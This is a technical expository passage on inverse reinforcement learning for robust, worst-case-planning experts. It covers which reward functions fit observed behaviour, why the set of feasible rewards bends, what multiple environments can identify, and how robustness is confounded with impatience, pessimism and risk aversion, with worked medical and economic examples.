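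These theorems concern what a learner can guarantee in the worst case, and none estimates a typical error. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 empirical study on that question by Chan and colleagues, which tried many models of human behaviour from psychology. It found that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these can shrink as the model becomes more accurate.

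## Which rewards fit when the expert's ambiguity set is known

Suppose the hospital's doctors truthfully tell the analyst which success rates they consider possible. The analyst can then use the robust formula and will no longer mistake their caution for a preference. But many reward functions will still explain the same prescriptions. A complete description of these reward functions exists for a nominal expert, and much of it carries over to a robust expert.

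### One reward for every value function

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward function that produces a given soft policy. They start from the observed policy $\pi$, which must give each action a positive probability, and from any function $V$ that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function makes $\pi$ the expert's policy and $V$ the expert's value function:

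$$r(s,a)=\eta\ln\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)V(s')$$

This is the soft policy formula solved for the reward. The policy determines only the differences between action values in each state, so it puts no restriction on $V$. With ten states and three actions, a reward function has 30 numbers. The policy has 20 independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The remaining 10 numbers are the values of the ten states.

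The simplest choice sets $V$ to zero everywhere, which leaves $r(s,a)=\eta\ln\pi(a|s)$. Under this reward, the expert has no reason to consider the next state. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted expert.

The same steps work for a robust expert under (s,a)-rectangularity. Write $\sigma_{sa}(V)$ for the lowest expected value of the next state over the set $\mathcal P_{sa}$. Solving the soft robust policy for the reward gives

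$$r(s,a)=\eta\ln\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\sigma_{sa}(V)$$

Every function $V$ still gives a reward that fits. With this reward, the value of action $a$ is $\eta\ln\pi(a|s)+V(s)$. The right-hand side of the soft robust Bellman equation is then $\eta\ln\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,e^{V(s)/\eta}$, which equals $V(s)$ because the action probabilities sum to one. So $V$ solves the equation. Mai and Jaillet proved that the equation has only one solution, so $V$ is the expert's value function, and the corresponding policy is $\pi$. Conversely, any reward that fits has a value function, and using that function as $V$ in the formula gives the reward.

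One number per state therefore remains undetermined, exactly as for a nominal expert. For the same $V$, the robust formula gives a reward higher by the discounted uncertainty penalty $\gamma u(s,a)$, because a cautious expert needs a larger reward to take an uncertain action as often as a nominal expert does.

### A feasible set with a bend

For a nominal expert, the undetermined part of the formula is linear in $V$, so the feasible set is flat. The average of two reward functions that fit therefore also fits. For a robust expert, the worst-case model changes with $V$, so the set is curved.

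For example, suppose an expert with discount factor 0.9 and temperature 1 chooses once between two actions, taking each with probability 0.5. The sure action always leads to state G. The uncertain action leads to either G or state B. Its nominal probability of leading to G is 0.5, but the expert thinks this could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The expert then stays in the state it reaches forever and collects that state's fixed reward at every step. B is worth 0 and G is worth $x$.

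Both actions are equally common, so they must have equal value, and their immediate rewards must offset any difference in future value. For a nominal expert, the uncertain action's immediate reward must exceed the sure action's by $0.9(x-0.5x)=0.45x$. For a robust expert, the difference is $0.63x$ if G is the better state ($x>0$), because the worst-case probability of reaching G is then 0.3. If G is the worse state ($x<0$), the worst-case probability is 0.7 and the difference is $0.27x$.

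| | Value of G | Extra reward, nominal expert | Extra reward, robust expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 10 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Second reward function | −10 | −4.5 | −2.7 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

The nominal average fits the data, but the robust average does not. When G and B are both worth 0, an expert takes the two actions equally often only if their rewards are equal. With an extra reward of 1.8 for the uncertain action, the expert would take it 86% of the time. So an analyst who reports the mean of many plausible reward functions for a robust expert may report one that fits the data badly, even if each of them fits perfectly.

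How the feasible set of rewards bends depends on the ambiguity set. With interval sets, the worst-case model puts as much probability on the lowest-valued states as the intervals allow, so it depends only on how the expert ranks the states. The feasible set consists of flat pieces, one for each ranking, that meet at kinks. An analyst who knows the ranking, for instance that recovery is better than relapse, can work on a single flat piece. With Kullback-Leibler balls, the feasible set curves smoothly because the worst case also depends on how much better one state is than another.

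### Hedging can hide a difference in reward

If the uncertainty about different actions is linked, even a known $V$ may not determine the reward. Nature then picks one compromise distribution for all actions together, but several compromises may be equally harmful, and each gives a different reward function.

Suppose action $a$ leads to G with probability $y$, action $b$ leads to G with probability $1-y$, and $y$ can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. An expert who takes each action half the time reaches G with probability 0.5 whatever $y$ is. Every $y$ is therefore equally bad for this expert, and the even split is optimal if the two actions are equally good for at least one $y$ in the range. If G is worth 10 and B is worth 0, the immediate reward of $a$ can be up to 7.2 higher or lower than that of $b$, and the expert will still choose evenly between them. An analyst who assumed unlinked uncertainty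 would conclude that the two rewards were equal.

### Changes to the reward that leave no trace

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) catalogues which changes to a reward function are undetectable from different kinds of data. It allows the reward $R(s,a,s')$ to also depend on the next state. For a soft nominal expert, the undetectable changes are combinations of two types.

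Potential shaping, the deposit trick from the first section, adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward of each transition. Redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the average reward under the nominal transition probabilities the same. For example, if an action is equally likely to reach G or B under those probabilities, redistribution could replace a reward of 5 in both states with 10 in G and 0 in B.

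Potential shaping also leaves a robust expert's behaviour unchanged, provided that the expert receives the extra amounts on the transitions that actually happen. With a reward that depends on the next state, the robust value of an action is

$$Q(s,a)=\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward and changes the value function from $V$ to $V-\Phi$. In the Bellman backup, the added $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels, which leaves the original reward plus discounted next-state value, minus $\Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every next state, the worst-case model does not change, and every action in the state loses the same value. The terms cancel along each individual path, so the result does not require rectangularity.

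The first section stated the trick using the average of $\Phi$ under known transition probabilities, but that version fails for a robust expert because it can change the expert's choices. Take the expert above with $x=10$ and an extra reward of 6.3 for the uncertain action, and let $\Phi$ be 10 in G and zero elsewhere. Shaping on actual transitions gives a reward of 9 on arrival in G and reduces the later value of G to zero. The sure action is then worth 9 and the uncertain action is worth $6.3+0.3\times9=9$, so the expert still chooses each action half the time. The averaged version gives a reward of 4.5 for the uncertain action wherever it leads. This raises the action's value to $6.3+4.5=10.8$, and the expert takes it 86% of the time.

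Redistribution fails for a similar reason. Suppose we subtract 4.5 from the uncertain action's reward when it leads to G and add 4.5 when it leads to B. The change averages to zero under the nominal probabilities, so a nominal expert ignores it. But it removes the risk for a robust expert. Arriving in G was worth 9 and arriving in B was worth 0, but now both are worth 4.5, so no probability in the range can hurt the expert. For the robust expert, the action's value rises by 1.8, the whole discounted penalty.

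An analyst can replace a reward that depends on the next state with its average over next states only if the expert is nominal. Cao and colleagues rely on this replacement when they remark that such rewards add no generality. Their remark doesn't extend to a robust expert, for whom the analyst has to decide whether the reward depends on the next state.

Some redistributions of reward do leave the expert's behaviour unchanged. In the example, the worst-case probability of G is 0.3, so the uncertain action's reward could rise by 7 in G and fall by 3 in B without affecting the expert, because the average under the worst-case model stays the same and G is still the better outcome. Lowering the reward by 7 in G and raising it by 3 in B would instead make B the better outcome. The worst-case probability of G would then be 0.7, and the expert's behaviour would change.

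Skalse and colleagues also show why redistribution matters when a reward is reused under new transition probabilities. For a nominal expert, redistribution can give an action any expected reward under the new probabilities, however little they differ from the old ones. A robust expert's behaviour limits this slightly. If an action is worth 9 in the worst case, it is worth at least 9 under every model in the ambiguity set, as long as the later states keep their values, but there is no such limit outside the set.

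### Experts who always take the best action

For experts without the soft bonus, Cao and colleagues describe an early method by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, published in 2000, in which the reward depends only on the state. The expert's action $a^*$ must lead to next states that are at least as good on average as those of every other action $a$:

$$\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a^*)V(s')\ \ge\ \sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)V(s')$$

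Here $V$ is the value of the observed policy. When the transition probabilities are fixed, $V$ is a linear function of the reward, so these inequalities are linear. Ng and Russell could therefore use linear programming, a fast standard method, to pick the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

For a robust expert, the condition becomes $\sigma_{sa^*}(V)\ge\sigma_{sa}(V)$. Both sides now contain a minimum over the ambiguity set, and $V$ is also a worst-case value. Doubling a reward that fits gives another that fits, but the average of two such rewards may not fit.

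Suppose the sure action now leads to a third state M, the uncertain action leads to G or B as before, and the expert always takes the sure action. The values G = 10, B = 0 and M = 3 fit, because the uncertain action is worth 3 in the worst case, no more than M. By symmetry, G = 0, B = 10 and M = 3 also fit. The average of these two sets of values is G = 5, B = 5 and M = 3, which doesn't fit. The uncertain action would then be worth 5 whether it led to G or B, so the expert would take it.

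Seeing an expert take the uncertain action narrows down the possible rewards much more than seeing the expert refuse it. An expert who takes it must consider it at least as good as M under every probability from 0.3 to 0.7. This gives two linear inequalities, one for each end of the range, where a nominal expert would give only one. An expert who refuses it needs only one probability in that range that makes it no better than M. However, a cautious expert takes the uncertain action less often, so the more informative choice is also rarer.

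### A second environment

Since one environment leaves the value function open, the obvious remedy is to watch the same expert in another. For two soft nominal experts with the same reward function, Cao and colleagues prove that two different discount factors, or two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, fix the reward up to a constant. Their condition is that the equation

$$w(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}P^1(s'|s,a)w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}P^2(s'|s,a)\tilde w(s')$$

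can hold for all states and actions only if at least one of the functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ is constant. In other words, no real change in the values of the states may imply the same change in reward in both environments.

This is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an equivalent condition on the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent equations it contains. For each action, write the transition probabilities in the two environments as square matrices $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$. With $S$ states and $k$ actions, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

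$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1}&I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k}&I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2S-1$$

There are $2S$ unknown state values, but the required rank is $2S-1$ because the reward is determined only up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank is very sensitive to small errors in the matrices, so an estimated matrix can pass the test when the true one would fail.

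They also show that a second discount factor in the same environment is not always enough. It works only if every non-constant function of the state has a different average next value under at least two actions. Variables that the expert cannot influence, such as the weather or a stock index, break this condition. If such a variable evolves independently of everything else, no number of environments will identify the reward of a nominal expert. For example, a farmer may love dry seasons but cannot make them more likely, so the farmer's choice of crops does not reveal this preference.

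For a robust farmer this argument can fail. Suppose one crop is worth 10 after a wet season and nothing after a dry one, another is always worth 4, and the chance of a wet season is between 0.3 and 0.7. The first crop has a worst-case expected value of 3, so the robust farmer plants the second. If every dry season is worth 10 more, whichever crop is planted, the first crop guarantees 10 while the second has a worst-case expected value of 7, so the farmer switches. A nominal farmer with a best estimate of 0.5 prefers the first crop by 1 in both cases. The extra value of dry seasons changes the robust farmer's choice because it offsets the risk of the first crop.

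For a robust expert observed in two environments, equating the two formulas for the same reward gives

$$V_1(s)-V_2(s)-\gamma_1\sigma^1_{sa}(V_1)+\gamma_2\sigma^2_{sa}(V_2)=\eta\ln\frac{\pi_2(a|s)}{\pi_1(a|s)}$$

for every state and action. The unknowns are again the two value functions. In the nominal case this system is linear, so it has either one solution up to a constant or a whole continuum of them. With the minima in $\sigma$, it can also have several isolated solutions.

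The expert who chooses between the sure and the uncertain action shows how. Suppose a large study finds that the uncertain action leads to G with a probability of exactly 0.5. A nominal expert already planned with that number and does not change. The robust expert, who used to split the choices evenly, now takes the uncertain action 86% of the time. The penalty has disappeared, and its discounted size was 1.8. The analyst can infer that G and B differ in value by 10, but not which of them is better:

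| | Extra reward of the uncertain action | Its advantage before the study | Its advantage after the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| G is worth 10 more than B | 6.3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| B is worth 10 more than G | −2.7 | 0 | 1.8 |

Both explanations fit both sets of data perfectly, but an analyst who finds one has no sign that the other exists. A rank test would not reveal it, because near either solution the equations are linear, with the worst-case probabilities in place of the known ones, and they determine a single answer.

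In this example, the ambiguity arises because the study narrowed the range from both ends. If it had found a probability of 0.8, the expert would take the uncertain action 99% of the time under the first explanation and 29% under the second. A second discount factor would also distinguish the two explanations here. So new information about the odds can serve as a second environment for a robust expert, but it works best when it moves the whole range in one direction.

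There appears to be no published theorem on when several environments identify a robust expert's reward. The closest result comes from economics. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) studies a single decision-maker who fears that a benchmark model is wrong and plans over an infinite horizon. With the benchmark held fixed, the data identify the worst-case model without assuming its functional form. They identify the decision-maker's preferences only locally, which rules out alternatives close to the true preferences but not distant ones, such as the one in the second row of the table.

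A robust expert in effect plays a game against nature. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions for recovering the payoffs of two soft players with opposed interests, but the analyst in that setting observes both players' strategies. Nature's strategy exists only in the robust expert's planning and never appears in the records.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

An analyst with several environments may be able to choose among them. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change the friction of a surface, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this situation in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

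Villin and colleagues' learner first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. At each later step, it picks the environment where a demonstration would add the most information. It measures information by how much the expert's policy would change in response to small changes in the reward, and gives priority to reward changes that earlier demonstrations provided little information about. They prove that the loss from using the learned reward in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This rate does not depend on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, some loss may remain however much data the learner collects, because none of the available environments provides information about the relevant part of the reward.

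In simulations, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. One test used 100 random mazes in which the expert received a reward for reaching any of three goals. A version of the method without the initial cycle did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often picked mazes that nobody could solve. These are useful because an expert who cannot reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that the other squares are all equally good. The advantage was small when all the environments were about equally different from one another, since taking them in turn is then close to the best plan. The theorem does not cover the version without the initial cycle, which produced the strongest results.

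This work assumes a soft nominal expert who knows the transition probabilities. Villin and colleagues extend the guarantee to experts who deviate from their model, with an additional error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. If the expert is robust, that error would not shrink with more demonstrations. Replacing the nominal formula with the robust one would remove the error but create a new problem. The information measure describes only small changes around the current estimate, so a learner that had settled on "G is better by 10" would have no reason to test whether B is better by 10. An analyst studying a robust expert can also leave the environment unchanged and give the expert better data about it, which would be useless with a nominal expert.

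### Acting on a reward that stays uncertain

Sometimes no further environment is available, and the analyst has to act with many rewards still in the feasible set. Most methods return one of them, more or less arbitrarily. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose starting from how the reward will be used. For each possible decision, the analyst computes the largest loss under any reward in the feasible set, then chooses the decision with the smallest such loss. Here the learner plans for the worst case, over rewards rather than transition probabilities.

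In one example, a simulated person, Alice, values three kinds of object on a road. The learner has six pieces of evidence about her preferences and must estimate how much she prefers one driving policy to another. Across the feasible set, the strength of this preference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The method returns the midpoint, 0.2, which cannot be wrong by more than 0.82, whereas a learner that picked an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true value is 0.39.

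If the goal is to report a reward function, the best answer by this standard may lie outside the feasible set. In the extreme case of the uncertain action, the difference in value between G and B is either 10 or −10, and the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0, which the data rule out. Lazzati and Metelli call this property counterintuitive. It is less troubling when the analyst only has to make a decision. Suppose a machine must choose between the same two actions, and the uncertain one is now known to lead to G with probability 0.8. The uncertain action is better by 4.5 if the difference is 10, and worse by 0.9 if it is −10. Always taking it therefore risks a loss of 0.9, and always refusing it risks a loss of 4.5, so the machine can make a reasonable choice without knowing which state the expert prefers.

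Two obstacles prevent applying the method to a robust expert. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, relies on averages of feasible rewards being feasible, which is true for the nominal demonstrations it accepts but not for robust ones. The method also needs limits on the reward, and Lazzati and Metelli assume that every reward is between 0 and 1. Without limits, the value of G in the original example could be any number, and so could the worst possible error. Even if both obstacles were overcome, the guarantee would hold only if the true reward were in the feasible set, so the analyst must have the right ambiguity set.

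## What behaviour cannot reveal when the ambiguity set is unknown

Analysts rarely know an expert's ambiguity set. Hospital records, for example, show what doctors prescribed and how patients fared, but not which success rates the doctors thought possible. With enough records, an analyst might hope to infer the ambiguity set and the reward together.

The expert's choices alone do not identify the ambiguity set. The formula that gives a soft robust expert's reward for any value function works for every (s,a)-rectangular ambiguity set, so each of these sets fits the records perfectly under some reward function. The records therefore cannot rule out any of them unless the analyst already knows something about the reward.

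Even when the reward is fully known, behaviour may not reveal whether an expert is planning for worst-case transitions. An impatient expert, a pessimistic one and a risk-averse one can each have the robust expert's reward function and make the same choices. Their choices differ when they receive new information or face new options, and a machine that has misidentified the reason for the expert's behaviour will then choose differently from the expert.

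### Fear that looks like impatience

Take an expert with discount factor 0.95 who gives the nominal model a weight of 0.9 and fears that, with weight 0.1, anything may happen. This is a contamination set with $R=0.1$, so the robust Bellman equation is

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+0.95\Big[0.9\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)V(s')+0.1\min_{x}V(x)\Big]\Big\}$$

The last term is 0.095 times the value of the worst state. It is the same for every action in every state, so it cannot affect any choice. To remove it, let $k=0.095\min_x V(x)/(1-0.855)$ and write $W(s)=V(s)-k$. Substituting gives

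$$W(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+0.855\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)W(s')\Big\}$$

This is the Bellman equation of a nominal expert with discount factor 0.855, so the two experts follow the same policy. The argument also works for soft policies, because a constant added to every action value cancels in the soft formula.

In general, behaviour depends only on the product $\gamma(1-R)$. An expert with discount factor 0.9 and $R=0.05$ also has a product of 0.855 and acts like the other two. The three experts have the same feasible set, so an analyst who estimates the discount factor along with the reward can recover the right rewards but still get the discount factor wrong.

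For example, a doctor can give a patient a quick remedy worth 6 now or start a therapy worth 10 after four more visits. Under the nominal model the therapy always works, and at a discount factor of 0.95 it is worth 8.15 today. But at each step the doctor gives weight 0.1 to the possibility that something will go wrong and leave the patient with nothing. This lowers the therapy's value to 5.34, so the doctor chooses the quick remedy. If better monitoring removed the danger, the doctor would switch to the therapy, but a machine that had learned a discount factor of 0.855 (0.95 × 0.9) would still choose the quick remedy.

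The equivalence holds only because the doctor's fear is unlimited. If the doctor feared only complications of the therapy, the worst state would vary with the action, so the last term would no longer be constant.

Economists have methods for estimating patience from choices, but these need an assumption about beliefs. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2022) uses decisions with a known final period, such as work before retirement. People's choices change as less of the future remains, and the pattern of change reveals how much weight they give to the future. The method assumes that people know the true transition probabilities. Applied to the fearful doctor, it would return a discount factor of 0.855, because the constant term drops out in every period. Tsubota contrasts this method with that of An and colleagues (2021), who take the discount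 factor as known and estimate beliefs. Given the correct discount factor of 0.95, an economist using their method could at best conclude that the doctor believes every action leads to the worst state at least 10% of the time.

### Fear that looks like patience

In other problems, a robust expert seems more patient than they are. In *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini (1999) studied a household that receives an uncertain income and decides how much to consume and save at a fixed interest rate. In their linear-quadratic-Gaussian model, savings and income follow linear equations, the household's loss is the square of its distance from a target, and income shocks are normally distributed. Hansen and colleagues proved that data on consumption and investment cannot separate robustness from patience in this model.

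QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, a lecture that reconstructs the paper's results, gives the steps. Let $\mu_t$ be the marginal utility of consumption at time $t$, the benefit of consuming slightly more. If the interest rate $i$ exactly offsets the discount factor, so that $\gamma(1+i)=1$, a nominal household saves until it expects marginal utility to stay the same. A robust household plans for lower income than its best estimate. In its worst-case model, consumption becomes scarcer and marginal utility grows by a factor $\zeta>1$ each period, so the household wants to save more. A lower discount factor $\hat\gamma$ makes saving less attractive. The two effects cancel exactly when

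$$\hat\gamma\,(1+i)\,\zeta=1$$

The feared growth factor $\zeta$ is constant in this model, so a single discount factor can offset the effect of the fear at every date. In other models, $\zeta$ could vary with the household's situation.

The difference in discount factors can be very small. In the lecture's example, a nominal household has a quarterly discount factor of 0.9971. A robust household with a robustness parameter of −0.0001, where zero means no fear, behaves identically if its discount factor is about 0.9968. QuantEcon's *A Robust LQ Bewley Model* extends the result to an economy of households that disagree about the model behind their income but save alike.

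An analyst who assumed that the robust household was planning for nominal transitions would overestimate its patience, but the same assumption about the doctor would lead to an underestimate. The errors go in opposite directions because savings are worth more to a household if its income falls, whereas a half-finished therapy is worth nothing to a patient if the worst case occurs. An analyst who suspects that an expert is planning robustly therefore cannot correct the estimated discount factor without knowing what the expert fears.

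### Planning for the worst and expecting it

Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the worst-case model $P^*$ satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P^*(s'|s,a)V(s')\Big\}$$

This is also the Bellman equation of a nominal expert who believes $P^*$. A doctor who plans for a success rate of 0.5 because the rate might be that low prescribes the same way as a doctor who believes the rate is 0.5. As long as the rewards and the ambiguity set don't change, the worst-case model doesn't either, so more records would not help us tell the two doctors apart.

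Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, insist on the distinction between planning for a model and believing it. Their decision-maker believes the nominal model is a good approximation, and the worst-case model is only a by-product of planning. But the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1952, in a remark Sargent quotes at the start of a later paper, that planning for the worst case is reasonable only if the worst-case distribution is itself reasonable given one's beliefs. This makes the distinction less sharp, because if the doctor finds 0.5 quite believable, planning for it and believing it may seem much the same.

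We can tell the two doctors apart by offering each a bet that pays 10 if the new treatment fails in a patient at another hospital. The pessimist thinks failure has a probability of 0.5 and values the bet at 5. The robust doctor considers success rates from 0.5 to 0.95, so she assumes the worst case for this bet, a failure rate of 0.05, and values it at only 0.5. Both doctors value the opposite bet, on success, at 5. Together the two bets pay 10 for certain. The pessimist's valuations add up to 10, but the robust doctor's add up to 5.5, which no single belief about the success rate can explain.

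### The nominal model and the size of the doubt

Many other doctors would also plan for a success rate of 0.5. If a doctor's ambiguity set is a Kullback-Leibler ball around a best estimate, the lowest success rate in it is 0.5 when the estimate is 0.8 and the radius is 0.223, and also when the estimate is 0.94 and the radius is 0.74. Both doctors would prescribe the same way as one who is certain that the rate is 0.5.

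*Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers*, by the economist Timothy Christensen, turns this trade-off into a general result. It mainly uses multiplier preferences, under which the decision-maker may consider any alternative to the nominal model but adds a charge for moving away from it. The charge is $\theta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a given action with nominal next-state distribution $\hat p$, the value of the future is

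$$\min_p\Big\{\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')+\theta\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}\Big\}=-\theta\ln\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')e^{-V(s')/\theta}$$

As in a Kullback-Leibler ball, nature multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{-V(s')/\theta}$ and rescales the result, which tilts the distribution exponentially towards bad outcomes. With $\theta=7.2$ and values of 10 for success and 0 for failure, the weight of success relative to failure falls to a quarter of its nominal level, and a nominal success rate of 0.8 becomes 0.5. A larger $\theta$ penalises departures from the nominal probabilities more heavily, and as $\theta$ grows without limit, the expert comes to plan with the nominal probabilities themselves.

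Christensen also considers a decision-maker with a Kullback-Leibler ball whose radius limits the total discounted divergence over all future periods, rather than the divergence at each state and action separately. Each such decision-maker behaves like one with multiplier preferences and a suitable $\theta$, although the two rank some plans differently.

The linear-Gaussian case makes the trade-off easy to see. In its simplest form, consumption growth each quarter is normally distributed, independent of the past, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $v$. The consumer's utility is the logarithm of consumption. A permanent change in consumption affects every later period, so lifetime value changes by $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the change in log consumption. Tilting the normal distribution leaves its spread unchanged and moves its mean to

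$$m^*=m-\frac{v^2}{\theta(1-\gamma)}$$

With a standard deviation of 0.5% and a discount factor of 0.995, the following consumers all plan for the same growth:

| Mean growth in the nominal model | $\theta$ | Mean growth in the worst-case model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | infinite | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.4% |
| 0.6% | 2.5 | 0.4% |

There is a continuum of such pairs. Data on growth and asset returns cannot distinguish between them, because returns depend on the consumer's beliefs only through the worst-case model.

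Christensen's Proposition 3.3 extends this beyond the linear-Gaussian case. For every positive $\theta$, there is a nominal model that leads to the same worst-case model and therefore the same observable restrictions. This nominal model is the worst-case model tilted back towards good outcomes by exactly as much as an expert with that $\theta$ would tilt the nominal model towards bad ones. The proposition holds even if the analyst knows the utility function, the discount factor and the entire worst-case model. Christensen calls the result "perhaps obvious" but useful for showing where the problem comes from.

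Proposition 3.2 is the positive counterpart. It gives a condition under which data can determine $\theta$ and the discount factor when the nominal model and the utility function are fixed. The data enter through pricing equations, which require each asset's price to equal its discounted, utility-weighted payoff under the worst-case model. A small mistake in either $\theta$ or the discount factor causes its own pattern of pricing errors across states and assets. If no combination of the two mistakes makes these pricing errors cancel everywhere, no nearby pair of values fits as well as the true one. Formally, the condition is that a matrix built from the two patterns is positive definite.

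So the nominal model has to come from outside the choice data. Earlier studies usually assumed that it was the model in some family that best approximated the process behind the data. That is a sensible guess for investors with decades of public statistics, but a weaker one for a doctor who has treated 20 patients and may have private reasons to expect a success rate different from the recorded one.

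### Doubt and dislike of risk

A risk-averse doctor may be certain that the new treatment works with probability 0.8 and still refuse it. Suppose this doctor judges each treatment by the average of its worst 40% of outcomes. Out of 100 patients, the worst 40 outcomes are 20 failures worth 0 and 20 successes worth 10, so the new treatment is worth 5, less than the standard treatment's 6. The robust doctor compares the same two values.

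The agreement holds because averaging over the worst 40% of outcomes under known probabilities is the same as taking the lowest expected value over an ambiguity set. That set contains every distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome by at most $1/0.4=2.5$, so the failure rate can rise from 0.2 to at most 0.5. The expected value is lowest when as much probability as this limit allows is moved to the worst outcomes, which gives the average over the worst 40%.

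In finance this rule is known as conditional value at risk, and it belongs to the family of coherent risk measures. Expressed in terms of value, these rules meet four conditions:

- A gamble that is at least as good in every outcome has at least as high a value.
- Adding a certain amount to a gamble adds the same amount to its value.
- Doubling all the payoffs doubles the value.
- Two gambles held together are worth at least as much as the sum of their separate values.

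When there are finitely many outcomes, a rule meets these conditions if and only if it is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions. Applying the rule separately at each step gives the robust Bellman equation with an (s,a)-rectangular ambiguity set. An expert who instead applies it once to the total return can behave differently.

Multiplier preferences can also be read as risk aversion. The expression $-\theta\ln\sum\hat p\,e^{-V/\theta}$ is the certain amount that a person with the utility function $-e^{-V/\theta}$ would accept in place of the gamble. At $\theta=5$, the new treatment is worth about 5.9, just below the standard one. A doctor who chooses the standard treatment may distrust the 0.8 figure, or may trust it and dislike the chance of failure. QuantEcon notes that in the household model, the robust and risk-sensitive problems have the same decision rule and "differ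 only in interpretation".

Economists have reinterpreted old estimates of risk aversion. According to QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, Tallarini could explain two puzzles about asset returns only with a coefficient of risk aversion of around 50 in one model of consumption and 75 in another. Lucas was sceptical of values that high. Barillas and colleagues (2009) then argued that much of the apparent risk aversion could be doubt about the model. Both interpretations fit the data equally well, so the argument for doubt depends on its being more plausible.

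Robust and risk-sensitive consumers can behave differently when they learn from noisy signals. Luo and Young (2011) studied consumers with limited attention who have to estimate their situation. The two types still save alike if both use the standard Kalman filter, which estimates a hidden quantity from noisy observations. If each type uses a filter that matches its own preferences, a more complicated equivalence replaces this simple one and holds only under certain conditions.

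### Hedging that looks like noise

Analysts can also misread deliberate randomness in an expert's choices. The expert in the first section who faced linked uncertainty did best by tossing a fair coin, but the best mixture is not always 50-50.

Suppose a clinic chooses between drugs $a$ and $b$ for a stream of similar patients. A fraction $x$ of patients carry a certain gene, and the clinic knows only that $x$ is between 0.1 and 0.9. Drug $a$ is worth 50 for carriers and 100 for everyone else, so its average value is $100-50x$. Drug $b$ is worth 140 for carriers and 40 for everyone else, an average of $40+100x$. If the clinic gives drug $a$ to a fraction $q$ of patients, the average value is

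$$q(100-50x)+(1-q)(40+100x)=40+60q+(100-150q)\,x$$

At $q=2/3$ the unknown $x$ drops out, so the clinic gets 80 whatever the gene's frequency. Drug $a$ alone could yield as little as 55, and drug $b$ alone as little as 50. The robust clinic therefore gives drug $a$ to two thirds of its patients.

An analyst who assumes a soft nominal expert with temperature 1 interprets odds of two to one as a difference in value of $\ln 2$, or about 0.7, and concludes that the clinic slightly prefers drug $a$. But if the clinic's best estimate of $x$ is 0.5, drug $b$ is worth 90 on average and drug $a$ only 75, so the analyst has the direction of the preference wrong and greatly underestimates its size.

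Changing the stakes can show whether the clinic is hedging. If every outcome became ten times as valuable, the robust clinic would still give drug $a$ to two thirds of its patients. A soft expert with the same temperature would raise the share of drug $a$ to 99.9%, because a difference of 0.7 would become 7. Genetic tests showing that $x$ was exactly 0.5 would also distinguish the two, because the robust clinic would then give drug $b$ to everyone, while a soft nominal expert who already planned with 0.5 would change nothing.

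A clinic with many patients has good reason to hedge like this. For a single patient, as in the coin example, randomising helps only if nature must fix $x$ first. Frequent switching between actions is therefore good evidence of hedging only if the expert could plausibly think of the uncertainty as fixed in advance.

### What a question, a bet and a trial can separate

The treatment example shows which additional data distinguish robustness, pessimism and risk aversion. All three doctors below refuse the new treatment, and each values it at 5. The robust doctor considers success rates from 0.5 to 0.95 possible, the pessimist believes the rate is 0.5, and the risk-averse doctor knows the rate is 0.8 but averages only the worst 40% of outcomes.

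| | Robust doctor | Pessimist | Risk-averse doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated best estimate of the success rate | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Value of a bet that pays 10 on failure | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Choice after a large trial finds a rate of 0.8 | new | new | standard |

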